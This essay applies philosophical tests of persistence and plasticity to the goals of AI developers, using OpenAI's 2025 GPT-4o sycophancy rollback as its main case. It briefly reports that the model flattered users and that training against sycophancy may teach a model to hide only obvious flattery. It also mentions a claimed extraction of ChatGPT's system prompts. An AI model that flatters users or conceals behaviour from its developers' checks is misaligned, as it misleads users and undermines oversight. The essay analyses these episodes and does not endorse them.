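# Persistence and plasticity tests for the goals of AI developers

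## What does it mean to test for an AI developer's goal?

Some philosophers and biologists identify a system's goals by two properties, persistence and plasticity. On their account, an end state is a system's goal if the system tends to return to it after a disturbance (persistence) and can reach it from different starting points or by different routes (plasticity). They developed the account in the mid-twentieth century for organisms and self-correcting machines, and it does not depend on what anyone says the system is for. One can also apply it to a company, including an AI developer. No published study appears to have scored an AI developer this way, so this section relies on arguments from philosophy and organizational research, and on documented cases.

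In one such case, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days after users complained that the chatbot was flattering them absurdly. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and conceded that such flattery can cause distress. Observers disagreed about what the company had been protecting. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reported that a surprising number of respected people in the field thought OpenAI had made the change deliberately and reversed it because of bad publicity. Lambert himself thought it was a training and evaluation error by a company that cares more about useful output than about holding attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, called the episode a "reputational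 stumble" and discussed it alongside the pressure on OpenAI to justify its valuation. John Pressman, a commentator quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that outsiders did not have enough detail to tell a deployment slip from an emergency.

OpenAI's mission statement does not settle what its goal is. When OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT's default personality, it wrote that it had designed the default personality to "reflect our mission". Someone could have cited the mission to defend either the release (people liked the new version) or the withdrawal (flattery misleads people), so a reader could not have predicted either decision from it.

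OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering model doesn't show what the company's goal was either. It spared users some bad advice, limited the embarrassment, and may have kept subscribers from leaving. To find out which of these mattered to the company, we would need cases where they called for different decisions, such as one where users loved the flattery and only psychiatrists objected.

### The company and its training process

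The test examines the *developer-plus-training system*, meaning an AI company together with the training process it uses to shape and reshape its models. The company decides what counts as misbehavior and can notice it in a model, but without the training process it could do little about it, just as a thermostat can do little without a heater.

In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The result is a base model, which writes fluently but is not yet much of an assistant. *Post-training* is the further training that turns the base model into a product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the base model on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them, and the model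 changes so that highly rated responses become more likely. The rating is the *reward signal*. There are usually several, and how heavily each one counts has a large effect on the model's behavior. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

Developers have two quicker tools for changing a model that is already in use. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and rewriting it changes the model's behavior without new training. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the withdrawal. By his account, the old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe",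 and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A *rollback* puts an earlier version of the model back into service, which took OpenAI about a day. *Retraining*, in a broad sense, means any change to a released model's behavior, whether through further training, a rollback, or new standing instructions.

The goal of this system is separate from any goal the resulting model may have. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". Whether GPT-4o had goals in any serious sense is an open question, but a test of the developer does not depend on the answer. A model may be disposed to win approval while the company that trained it works to remove that disposition, and a company may pursue revenue through a model that is indifferent to money. For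 the test, the model's behavior is something like the temperature of a room, which drifts and which the developer either corrects or leaves alone.

However, the comparison overstates how reliable the developer's measurements are. Adler also warned that a company trying to train a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it to avoid only obvious sycophancy. A developer can therefore believe it has restored the behavior it wanted when it has only stopped detecting the problem. Whether it keeps measuring after the fix is therefore part of the evidence about its goal.

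### Six candidate goals

To check whether a system returns to an end state, we must first specify that end state. A *candidate goal* is an end state that someone proposes as the system's aim. Six candidate goals are worth considering for AI developers.

| Candidate goal | What the system would return to | An event that would push it away |
|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Conduct that serves the published purpose, even at a cost | A profitable product turns out to harm its users |
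| Most capable model | A place at or near the front in capability | A rival releases a better model |
| Score on an internal metric | A target value, such as the share of users who come back each day | The number drops after a change to the model |
| Revenue | A level or growth path of income | Customers leave or prices collapse |
| Survival of the firm | Enough money, staff and legal permission to carry on | Investors withdraw or a court threatens the business |
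| Wishes of the owner | Whatever the controlling person or group wants | The model publicly contradicts that person |

One company's history can support several rows at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees with a team at The New York Times, trace the company from a non-profit founded in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, through a period when success meant impressing people with research demonstrations, to a consumer business. When Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, had the company start tracking usage in early 2023, some colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure.

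The metric has its own row because a company can keep pursuing a number after its original reason for doing so no longer applies. OpenAI's spokesperson told the same reporters that the company looks at whether users return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. On that description, the return rate is a way to measure usefulness. But if the company learned that people were returning because the chatbot fed their delusions, and it still defended the return rate, there would be a fair case that the return rate itself was the goal.

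### Perturbation, persistence and plasticity

Suppose a thermostat holds a room at 20°C and someone opens a window on a cold day. The open window is a *perturbation*, an event that pushes the system away from a candidate goal. The temperature drops, the thermostat switches on the heater, and the room warms up again. This is *persistence*, the tendency to compensate for perturbations and get back on course to the same end state. The *restoring force* is whatever does the compensating, in this case the heater and its switch.

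A homing torpedo shows *plasticity* better. It steers by the sound of the target ship, so it can reach the ship from many starting positions and steer back if a current carries it off course. Duke University's *Teleology*, a page on the biologist Daniel McShea's work, gives the human example of a man who stops for a newspaper on his way to the post office, takes a phone call, goes around a closed road, and then posts his letter.

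The definitions go back to Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, among others. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Nagel wanted an account that relied on the organization of a system's parts, because he thought it hopeless to explain every goal by someone's intention. A tadpole, for example, develops into a frog without wanting to. With such an account, we can study a company like OpenAI without deciding whether it has beliefs and desires over and above those of its employees. We only need to find out what it compensates for, and how.

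Persistence and plasticity both come in degrees, and they can depend on the direction of the push. A thermostat wired only to a heater can warm a cold room to 20°C, however cold it starts, but cannot cool a hot one. A company might likewise respond within hours to a model change that drives users away, and take months to respond to one that users enjoy but that harms some of them. Tests need to push from more than one direction, because an observer who saw only the quick response would overestimate the company's concern for its users.

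The tests also have to separate possible goals that usually vary together. Okasha discusses philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change depth during the day to keep the light around them at a roughly constant intensity. Wright thought this benefited them by supplying oxygen, while Okasha says it more probably helps them avoid predators. Watching the plankton in a lake would not reveal whether they track light, oxygen or predators, because light varies with the other two. An experimenter could find out by using a lamp to change the light independently. At an AI company, usage similarly tends to vary with revenue, and sometimes with users' welfare.

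The GPT-4o withdrawal shows a little plasticity in this sense, because OpenAI pursued three routes to the same end state, a less flattering chatbot. It rewrote the system prompt on a Sunday night, began the rollback on Monday, and promised changes to its training methods. But a less flattering chatbot is a means that could serve several of the six candidate goals, and is not itself one of them.

### Beer's slogan and Alexander's objection

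A much better-known way of inferring purpose from behavior is the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", coined by Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or* (Jose, 2022) quotes his advice that an observer should "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". Beer, who had spent his career with clients who meant well but got disappointing results, saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. *Systems* (Dash, 2024) interprets the slogan strongly, saying it is useful to start by assuming that a system's outputs are precisely what it was designed to produce.

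Beer accepted that a system's purpose comes from whoever describes it. In one of his examples, a car company moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car broke down in new ways while he waited. He guessed that the company saw this arrangement as a way to tie up less capital in parts, while he saw the same arrangement as a system for not supplying them.

Scott Alexander attacked the slogan in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A cancer hospital cures about two-thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as possible, and it falls short because cancer is hard to cure. The New York bus system emits a lot of carbon dioxide as a side effect of carrying passengers. Someone who takes the slogan literally can't account for failures or side effects, and is apt to pick out the worst thing an institution does and call it the institution's purpose.

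His follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (short for "the purpose of a system is what it does"), contains something close to a perturbation test. If the hospital were on track to cure 70% of its patients next year and an adviser proposed a way to bring the figure back down to 66%, it would dismiss him on the spot. If it were offered a cheap and easy way to raise the figure, it would eventually accept. The hospital's responses to these proposals would show whether it aims to cure 66% of patients or as many as possible, which years of records showing a steady 66% could not.

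Applying the slogan means inferring a system's purpose from its outcomes, whereas applying the test means looking for the outcomes that the system restores. In April 2025 OpenAI's training process produced flattery, so on a literal reading of Beer, flattery was its purpose. But the company removed the flattery even though doing so hurt it somewhat, and a state that a system works to leave is unlikely to be its goal. A system can also have a goal that it fails to reach, as a homing torpedo does when it runs out of fuel. Alexander makes the same point about Iran's intelligence service, which often fails to keep Israeli agents out. Assuming that it is trying to keep them out still makes its behavior easier to predict.

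Beer's defenders still have one good argument, which was the most popular interpretation among Alexander's commenters. If a system consistently fails at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it serves some other purpose. Alexander agrees, and objects only to a slogan that makes another purpose the sole explanation. The test can use a narrower version of the argument, in which a failure is evidence against a developer's professed goal if the developer knows about it, could easily correct it, and leaves it alone for years. This inference depends mostly on whether the developer could easily correct the failure, which is often the hardest part to establish from outside.

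Alexander also doubts that anyone should study human institutions only through their outward behavior. When President Biden restricted exports of advanced chips to China, the restriction alone was consistent with a wish to protect Chinese children from video games. Nobody believed that was his goal, because people could also look at what his administration said and who had lobbied it. A test for an AI developer's goal has no reason to ignore such evidence. Memos and interviews can show which disturbance the company noticed and what its response was supposed to repair, but they cannot replace evidence of the response itself.

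Alexander's last difficulty is harder to resolve. One commenter had proposed asking whether a system would gladly switch to doing the good without the bad. Alexander replied with a charity whose board, staff and donors would happily help the poor without paying the chief executive a high salary, but whose chief executive would not, and asked what the charity's purpose would then be. AI companies contain such factions too. Before the GPT-4o update was released, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off, but the people who trusted the usage figures prevailed. A single decision like this may show only which faction won that argument. If the company returns to the same end state after different people have won, there is more reason to attribute that end state to the company.

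## When does an end state count as a goal?

A marble in a bowl also returns to an end state. It rolls back to the bottom after a push in any direction, but few people would say it has the goal of being there. If a goal were just a state that something returns to, we would learn very little about a company from the test. Philosophers and scientists have been trying since the 1940s to work out what a homing torpedo has that a marble lacks, and what we can conclude about an AI developer depends on their answers.

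### Negative feedback

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came to the subject through an unsuccessful gunnery project. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project led him to think of purposeful behavior as behavior that narrows the gap between the current state and an intended one, in this case the distance between the exploding shells and their target.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, applied the idea to both animals and machines. They proposed studying an object from outside by comparing the events that affect it with the changes it makes in its surroundings. They called its behavior purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else, as a torpedo does when it hits a ship. They admitted that this definition was vague, so they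 singled out behavior under *negative feedback*, in which the object's distance from the goal controls what it does next, and signals from the goal restrict output that would overshoot.

Some purposeful behavior has no feedback while it is under way. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that it can't correct its aim if the frog moves. A developer that rolled back a model and never checked whether the complaints had stopped would resemble the snake. A developer that measured the new model and adjusted it again would be closer to the torpedo and give an observer better evidence of what it was adjusting toward.

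Rosenblueth and colleagues also separated behavior that relies on prediction from behavior that doesn't. A cat runs to where the mouse will be, while an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. Prediction complicates a test of persistence, because a company that foresees a loss of users may change its plans before anyone leaves. An observer who waits for user numbers to drop will then see neither a perturbation nor a response.

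### Does the designer's intention matter?

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) distinguishes the purpose people have for a machine from any purpose in the machine's own operation. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement doesn't work toward any final condition. A gun works the same way whether someone aims it or fires it at random. A homing torpedo is different because its own mechanism steers it to the target.

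The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behavior is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. He also suggested that it is hard to identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

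Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down (quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*). They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. According to Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, they also seem to have counted some very simple things as goal-directed, including a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. Taylor answered that the reply had cleared up some difficulties but left the fundamental ones. His own account explained purpose by beliefs and desires, including tacit ones, such as a man's belief that his chair will hold him.

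Taylor's approach is easier to apply to a company than to a torpedo, since a company consists of people with beliefs and desires. But those people often want different things, as they did at OpenAI before it released the flattering update. An observer would still need a way to decide whose desires count as the company's.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also argued that a machine's goal can differ from the one its designer had in mind, since a complex weapon could pursue people its designer never meant to kill. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, adds that a system that came about by accident could still have a goal if its parts were organized in the right way. On such accounts, a designer's intention is neither sufficient nor necessary for a goal.

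OpenAI's original mission shows what its founders intended, but the company may now return to a different end state after a disturbance. A company can also come to pursue a usage figure without anyone having decided that it should, perhaps because each team found that its proposals went through more easily when the figure was rising.

### Nagel's analysis, step by step

The biologist E. S. Russell summed up the main observation about goal-directed activity in a rule that appears in the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*: "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it." Later philosophers tried to turn this rule into a definition.

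G. Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) introduced the term *directive correlation*. A response meets the definition only if it suited the circumstances that arose and would have changed to suit different ones. For example, if a developer releases a model a week after its rival does, we can call this a defense of its lead only if the developer would have acted differently had the rival waited.

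R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), concentrated on plasticity. By different starting points he meant different environmental conditions, not just different positions in the same environment. By this demanding standard, a company that recovers its revenue after several bad quarters in a growing market has shown less plasticity than one that also recovers when investors abandon the whole industry.

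Ernest Nagel gave the most careful version in *The Structure of Science* (1961). One of his examples, which Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, presents in simplified form, is the system that keeps the water in a mammal's blood at about 90%. Nagel's analysis goes as follows:

1. Choose a system S, its environment E and a possible goal state G. Here S is the blood together with the kidneys and muscles, and G is a water content of about 90%. G should be distinctive of the system, rather than a state it merely happens to be in.
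2. List the parts of S that affect whether it is in G, and give each part a variable. The kidneys take water out of the blood at a rate *k*, and the muscles release water into it at a rate *m*. The values of all these variables at a given moment make up the state of S at that moment.
3. Suppose that S is in G, and that one variable then changes by enough to take S out of G if the others stayed as they were. Nagel calls such a change a *primary variation*. The muscles might start to release more water, for example.
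4. S is *directively organized* toward G if, for some range of primary variations, the other parts change in such a way that S stays in G or heads back toward it. In this case the kidneys would remove water faster.
5. Add a variable for the environment, so that outside disturbances count as well.

Suppose the animal takes in water at a rate *d* and loses it through sweat at a rate *s*, while its muscles release water into the blood at a rate *m* and its kidneys remove it at a rate *k*. The net flow into the blood is then *d* + *m* − *k* − *s*, and the water content holds steady when this sum is zero. When the animal drinks, *d* goes up and the sum becomes positive. The kidneys then remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly until the sum is negative, and it stays negative until the extra water has gone. Many combinations of *m* and *k* would have this effect, which is why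 the end state varies less than the route to it.

The definition doesn't specify a mechanism, so we can also apply it to a company. Let G be a certain share of ChatGPT users returning each day. Suppose a round of post-training makes the model colder, which would lower that share if nothing else changed. If the company then rewrites the system prompt, and adds a new feature when the rewrite isn't enough, it has compensated for a primary variation in Nagel's sense.

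The range in the fourth step makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. Kidneys can cope with a few glasses of water but not an unlimited amount, and a company may be able to recover from a bad week but not a bad year. Braithwaite and Nagel gave no minimum range, and any number would have been arbitrary.

Nagel returned to the subject in his 1977 Dewey Lectures, where he considered a rival idea from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who explained goal-directed processes by the programs that control them. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports Nagel's counterexample, the knee-jerk reflex, which is controlled by a program but has no persistence. Similarly, many companies will publish an apology after any embarrassing incident, but we can infer little about their goals from the apology unless we also know what they do when it fails.

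### The equilibrium problem

The marble in the bowl passes both original tests. It is plastic because it can reach the bottom from many starting points, and persistent because it comes back after each push. A pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind also passes, and Nagel conceded that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium does too. He thought that calling all of them goal-directed would make the concept superfluous, because it would no longer distinguish some processes from others.

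Bedau adds that the tests would give the wrong answer for broken systems. A faulty thermostat might reliably hold a room at 35°C, and the tests would then imply that 35°C was its goal. It also doesn't help to say that a system has a goal if people take an interest in the state it returns to. Some species that no one will ever discover have goals, and the marble doesn't gain a goal because someone cares whether it returns to the bottom.

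Nagel's solution was to add an *independence condition*, which he took from Sommerhoff. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur at the same time as any value of the others. The marble fails this condition because, under the laws of motion, how far it is up the side determines the force that pulls it back.

Nagel's example of a system that passes is the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Its arms spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam to the cylinders and slows the engine down. If we unhitch the governor from the engine, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. Speed and spread vary together only because someone built the machine that way, not because a law of nature connects them.

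According to Suppes, the condition requires only that no *known* law of nature determines how the variables are connected, and Nagel accepted that this makes the condition depend on the current state of science. Nagel had already doubted in 1961 that the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. Before Newton, people thought that stones fall and smoke rises because each seeks its natural place. Once the physics was understood, people stopped classing these motions as goal-directed.

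An AI developer easily meets the independence condition, since no law of nature requires a company to retrain a model when users complain about it. The condition is still useful for ruling out connections that hold automatically. If the number of users stays the same, the share who return each day can't rise without the number who return also rising, so it would be a mistake to treat the second change as the company's response to the first. A company that has run out of both cash and credit will stop spending whatever its goals are, so its spending cuts are much weaker evidence of its goals than cuts by a company that could have gone on spending. Market pressure might also steer a company as the sides of the bowl steer the marble. In Daniel McShea's theory, a surrounding structure like this, which he calls a field, is what directs an entity back toward its goal.

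### Bedau's pendulums

Mark Bedau, a philosopher at Reed College, didn't think the independence condition could be made to work. Nagel had not said exactly which variables must be independent, so Bedau looked for a counterexample to each possibility.

A system can have two or more independent variables without having a goal. Requiring at least two would exclude the simplest pendulum, but not one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature. Temperature and gravity both affect that pendulum's motion, and neither determines the other. A pendulum hung from a balloon would also qualify, because gravity gets slightly weaker as the balloon rises, and the balloon's height depends on the air pressure. Neither pendulum has a goal. Most real pendulums would meet the requirement too, because air resistance and changes in length also affect them.

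Temperature and air pressure do nothing to bring the bob back, so we could require at least two independent *restoring* forces. The kidneys and muscles would meet this requirement, but so would a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath it, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. It seems absurd that adding a magnet could give a pendulum a goal. If we also require the restoring forces to be coordinated, we exclude the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood, not to the other.

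Perhaps, then, the forces that push the system away should be independent of the forces that bring it back. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had already seen that in any goal-directed system that is working properly, these forces balance each other and so are not independent. Nagel responded by allowing for any balance that the system itself produces, as a steam engine does with its governor attached. Without the governor, the balance disappears. But Bedau pointed out that the same is true of the marble, which no longer rolls back if the bowl is shattered. The shape of the bowl is part of the system's structure, just as the connection between the governor and the engine is.

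The last proposal he considered was that the causal connection between the disturbance and the response must be complicated and indirect. He answered it by designing an elaborate pendulum. It hangs from a balloon by a rubber band inside a gravity-free chamber, and a distant waterfall powers its electromagnet. The length of the rubber band depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connection in this pendulum is complicated and indirect, but the pendulum has no more of a goal than the simple one.

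### Bedau's appeal to value, and some replies

Bedau concluded that the marble has no goal because its behavior lacks value. Its return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anything, whereas a woodpecker benefits from finding grubs and the people who use a steam engine benefit from its steady speed. To support this, he imagined an animal with a marble and bowl inside its body as an organ of balance, and people who use a marble and bowl to check whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble moves exactly as before, but it now serves a purpose as part of a larger goal-directed system. He argued that the larger system's complexity can't explain the difference, because a solar system can also be complex and contain simple equilibrium systems without having any goals.

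Bedau used "value" to mean that something promotes the interests of a being that has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but it isn't good for the whirlpool in a draining bathtub, even though the whirlpool needs water to continue. He thought value was necessary for a goal but not sufficient. He also allowed that it may be enough for an appropriate person to have believed in or intended the benefit, even if it isn't real.

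One way to defend Nagel is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only to a very low degree, because it comes back only from places inside the bowl. In *Teleology*, Tugby asks why Nagel didn't accept this, given that he already believed goal-directedness comes in degrees. It would also answer his worry that the concept would become superfluous, since we could still distinguish between systems by how much disturbance they can compensate for.

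Another reply is to require negative feedback as well. The marble and the pendulums have no part that detects how far they are from the end state and uses the result to correct their course. Bedau thinks objections like his also apply to definitions based on internal mechanisms, but his elaborate pendulum doesn't obviously show this, because it responds to the traffic on a bridge and not to a measurement of the bob's position.

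I think the most useful reply for our purposes comes from Bedau's own example.

The marble moves the same way whether or not that benefits anyone. Whether we should call its end state a goal may depend on that benefit, but persistence and plasticity are enough to predict what will happen after the next push, and an outside observer of a company mostly needs to make such predictions.

Bedau's condition would exclude few of AI developers' end states anyway. Revenue benefits shareholders, and a more capable model benefits at least some of its users. The hardest case is an internal metric that keeps rising although it no longer benefits anybody, but somebody at the company probably still believes that it is beneficial.

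### Goals that a system never reaches

The examples so far have been systems that usually succeed. Braithwaite's account depends on success, because a system can show plasticity only by reaching its end state. But plenty of behavior has a goal that it never reaches. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. Tugby's *Teleology* mentions scientists who search for an element they have no hope of finding. If the goal doesn't exist, there can't be several routes to it, and it can't send back the signals that negative feedback requires.

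Rosenblueth and colleagues had themselves described another sort of failure. A machine that follows a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and then turn too far the other way. If nothing damps these swings, they grow until the machine misses the light completely. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such a machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their lips, until the water spills.

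A developer might keep overcorrecting a chatbot's tone, making it colder after complaints about flattery and then much warmer after complaints about coldness, without ever reaching the tone it wants. The developer would seem to have no goal if we looked only at the tones it achieved. The corrections are more informative because the developer makes each one when the chatbot is too warm or too cold, which indicates a target somewhere in between.

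The problem of failure is especially serious for a stated mission. OpenAI has never been in a state where artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so it can't return to that state after a disturbance. An observer can still check whether the company gets back on course toward it. This is enough under Nagel's definition, which covers systems heading for G as well as those already there. But if nobody has seen the system reach G, its course may be consistent with other end states too. Scheffler, whose cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

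### What would have happened otherwise

The obvious reply is to look at what the system *would* do. The cat never catches a mouse, but if one had appeared, the cat would have chased it and changed direction if the mouse did. Nagel sometimes took this approach, describing what the kidneys and muscles would have done if more or less water had entered the blood.

Tugby argues that this reply has the same problem as attempts to define dispositions, which are properties like fragility or solubility. The simplest kind of definition says that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck. The philosopher C. B. Martin's counterexample to such definitions is a live electrical wire connected to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Philosophers call the machine a *fink* because it removes the disposition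 just when the disposition would have shown itself.

Goals can have finks too. Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would offer it some salmon, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat would still have been waiting for a mouse until then. Similarly, a crisis that would have tested a company's commitment to safety might also bring in new owners who don't share it. We would learn little from their response about what the company was aiming at before they arrived.

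David Lewis tried to repair the definition of dispositions by requiring the thing to keep the internal property that underlies the disposition for long enough to produce the effect. Someone could add a similar requirement for the cat's psychological state. But this requirement doesn't deal with *antidotes*, which leave the thing unchanged and block the effect from outside. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent it by absorbing radiation. Similarly, a court order might stop a company from withdrawing a product that it was disposed to withdraw.

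There are also *mimickers*, which produce the effect without the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile, but when it is struck, the noise annoys a man nearby so much that he tears it apart. Similarly, a developer that fixed harmful models only because a regulator forced it to would appear from its record to aim at its users' welfare. Tugby finds something similar in the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that aims to kill but systematically misses slightly and only wounds, so that wounding seems to be its goal.

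Saying that the system would reach its goal if there were no obstacles doesn't satisfactorily rule out all such cases. A complete list of obstacles would be endless, and if an obstacle is anything that stops the system from reaching its goal, the statement is trivial, because it means only that the system would reach its goal unless something stopped it. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that a better definition is impossible, but he thinks the record of failure makes it worth considering the opposite view, that goal-directedness is a real property of certain systems and explains what they would do, instead of consisting in it.

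Some philosophers have proposed that a system's goal is whatever end state it represents internally, such as the temperature set on a thermostat's dial. Critics doubt that a thermostat can literally represent anything. A company plainly can, in its budgets, targets and dashboards, which are good places to look for candidate goals. But a company usually represents many end states, including the one in its mission statement, so we would still have to find out which of them guides its corrections.

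Finks, antidotes and mimickers are less damaging to a test of a company's goals than to a definition of goal-directedness. The tester can check each case for new owners, court orders and regulators, and give less weight to the cases where they appear. Tugby's *Teleology* itself allows that patterns of behavior may well be evidence of goal-directedness, even if they don't constitute it.

If a developer restores its revenue after several different shocks, by different means, and without anything outside the company forcing it to, this is good evidence that it is disposed to do so after shocks of roughly those kinds and sizes. It is much weaker evidence about what anyone at the company intends. The people who set prices, train the models and decide on release dates may each be responding to their own figures, and revenue may recover without any of them meaning to protect it. A chief executive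 may also sincerely intend to put the mission first while running a company that has no tendency to return to that mission after a shock.

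## How could persistence and plasticity be measured in a company?

Recovering lost revenue after ten of twelve setbacks is weak evidence that a company aims at revenue unless we know how often revenue would have recovered anyway. Lee and McShea (2020) faced the same problem with living things in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. They proposed one formula for persistence and another for plasticity, and tried both on bacteria and a human volunteer. They designed the formulas for systems that most people already agree have goals, and they gave no score above which an end state counts as a goal.

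### Persistence

Suppose we record an animal's position at regular intervals and call each change of position a move. If *G* of its *N* moves bring it closer to a goal, the share *G*/*N* is a rough measure of persistence. This share is too generous, because an animal that wandered at random would also get closer some of the time. Lee and McShea therefore subtract the chance baseline, *R*, which is the share of moves toward the goal that random wandering would produce in the same surroundings:

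P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

The top of the fraction is the excess over chance, and the bottom is the largest possible excess. P is 1 if every move is toward the goal and 0 if the animal does no better than chance. On an open line, half of all random moves lead toward the goal, so R is 0.5. An animal that makes 80 of its 100 moves toward the goal then has a P of 0.6.

R changes with the surroundings. Lee and McShea illustrate this with a grid on which pieces move one step at a time along the lines. A piece at the edge may have three possible moves, only one of which leads toward the goal, so R is 0.33. In a corner, every possible move may lead toward the goal, so moving toward it is not evidence of persistence. R is then 1, and P has no value because the formula divides by zero.

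P can also change with distance from the goal. A blindfolded person looking for a pizza in a field has no persistence until he is close enough to smell it, and an average over the whole field would hide this. Lee and McShea therefore calculate P separately for each band of distance. The equivalent for a company would be to calculate P separately for small and large shortfalls.

### Plasticity

For plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of each path to the goal against the distance at which it started, and find the slope *S* of the line that fits best. Plasticity is then

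Q = 1/S

An animal that always goes straight to its goal travels exactly the starting distance, so S and Q are both 1. If each extra meter of starting distance adds two meters of travel, S is 2 and Q is 0.5.

Nagel and Sommerhoff asked whether a system can reach its goal from a variety of starting points. Lee and McShea point out that even a random walk along a line or across a plane reaches the goal eventually, so they measure how much longer the path becomes as the start moves further away. Q therefore doesn't measure how many different routes the system can take, and an observer who cares about routes has to record them separately.

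P and Q can diverge. Lee and McShea imagine a man who always has his goal in mind but works toward it in tiny zigzags. Nearly all of his moves bring him closer, so P is high, but his path is very long and Q is low. They contrast him with a woman who mostly drifts sideways but covers a lot of ground on the rare occasions when she concentrates.

### Bacteria and a warm metal plate

In the bacterial demonstration, *E. coli* swam in a narrow channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. Lee and McShea recorded each bacterium's position every half second and counted a move as good if it led toward the higher concentration. Over most of the channel, P was about 0.04. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were good, or 52.3% against the 50% expected by chance. A dozen moves would be too few to detect such a weak tendency.

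Lee and McShea then drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel and compared the paths of the bacteria that reached it. Q was 0.714 for this line and 0.502 for another line further up the gradient.

The human volunteer had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. The plate had a 17 by 9 grid, and the volunteer always started in the middle and moved one grid point at a time. In 40 runs, with the source in a new place each time, P ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to about 12 grid units. Q was 0.176, because each extra unit of distance added between five and six steps.

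On average, the volunteer first felt the heat at about 3.9 units, and P was clearly higher within that range. But P was also above zero further out, where he could not feel the heat. Lee and McShea explain that he could see the edges of the plate and tended to move away from them to explore new ground. Their value of R accounted for the moves that the edge made impossible but not for this tendency, so R was too low and P was too high. At the greatest distance, P reached its maximum of 1.00, but that value was based on only two moves.

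Lee and McShea draw no conclusion from the difference between the human and bacterial scores, because the two tasks had so little in common. The same caution applies to comparing two AI developers if one is a young company that depends on investors and the other belongs to a search engine company with its own income.

### An invented company

Imagine an AI company that suffers several setbacks over two years and makes 12 important decisions in response. Ten push revenue back toward its earlier path, and two push it further away. If half of the company's available options would have helped revenue, R is 0.5 and P is 0.67. If three-quarters would have helped, R is 0.75 and P is 0.33.

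Whether the record is surprising also depends on R. If the 12 decisions were independent, a company that wasn't aiming at revenue would make ten or more favorable decisions about 2% of the time if R were 0.5, but about 39% of the time if R were 0.75. With R at 0.75, P would also drop from 0.33 to zero if we reclassified one of the ten favorable decisions as having hurt revenue.

There is a good case for the higher figure, because a company needs money for almost anything it might want to do. Most options its managers seriously consider after a setback will therefore protect revenue, whatever they want the money for. An observer who assumed a baseline of 0.5 would repeat the mistake with the metal plate. A better way to estimate R is to list the options realistic at the time and count how many would have helped.

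If we set R to how often the company's decisions favor revenue in quiet periods, when nothing has gone wrong, we would subtract the tendency we want to measure. Lee and McShea define persistence as a tendency to move toward the goal from any point, whatever put the system there. A company that is always aiming at revenue will therefore favor it in quiet periods too.

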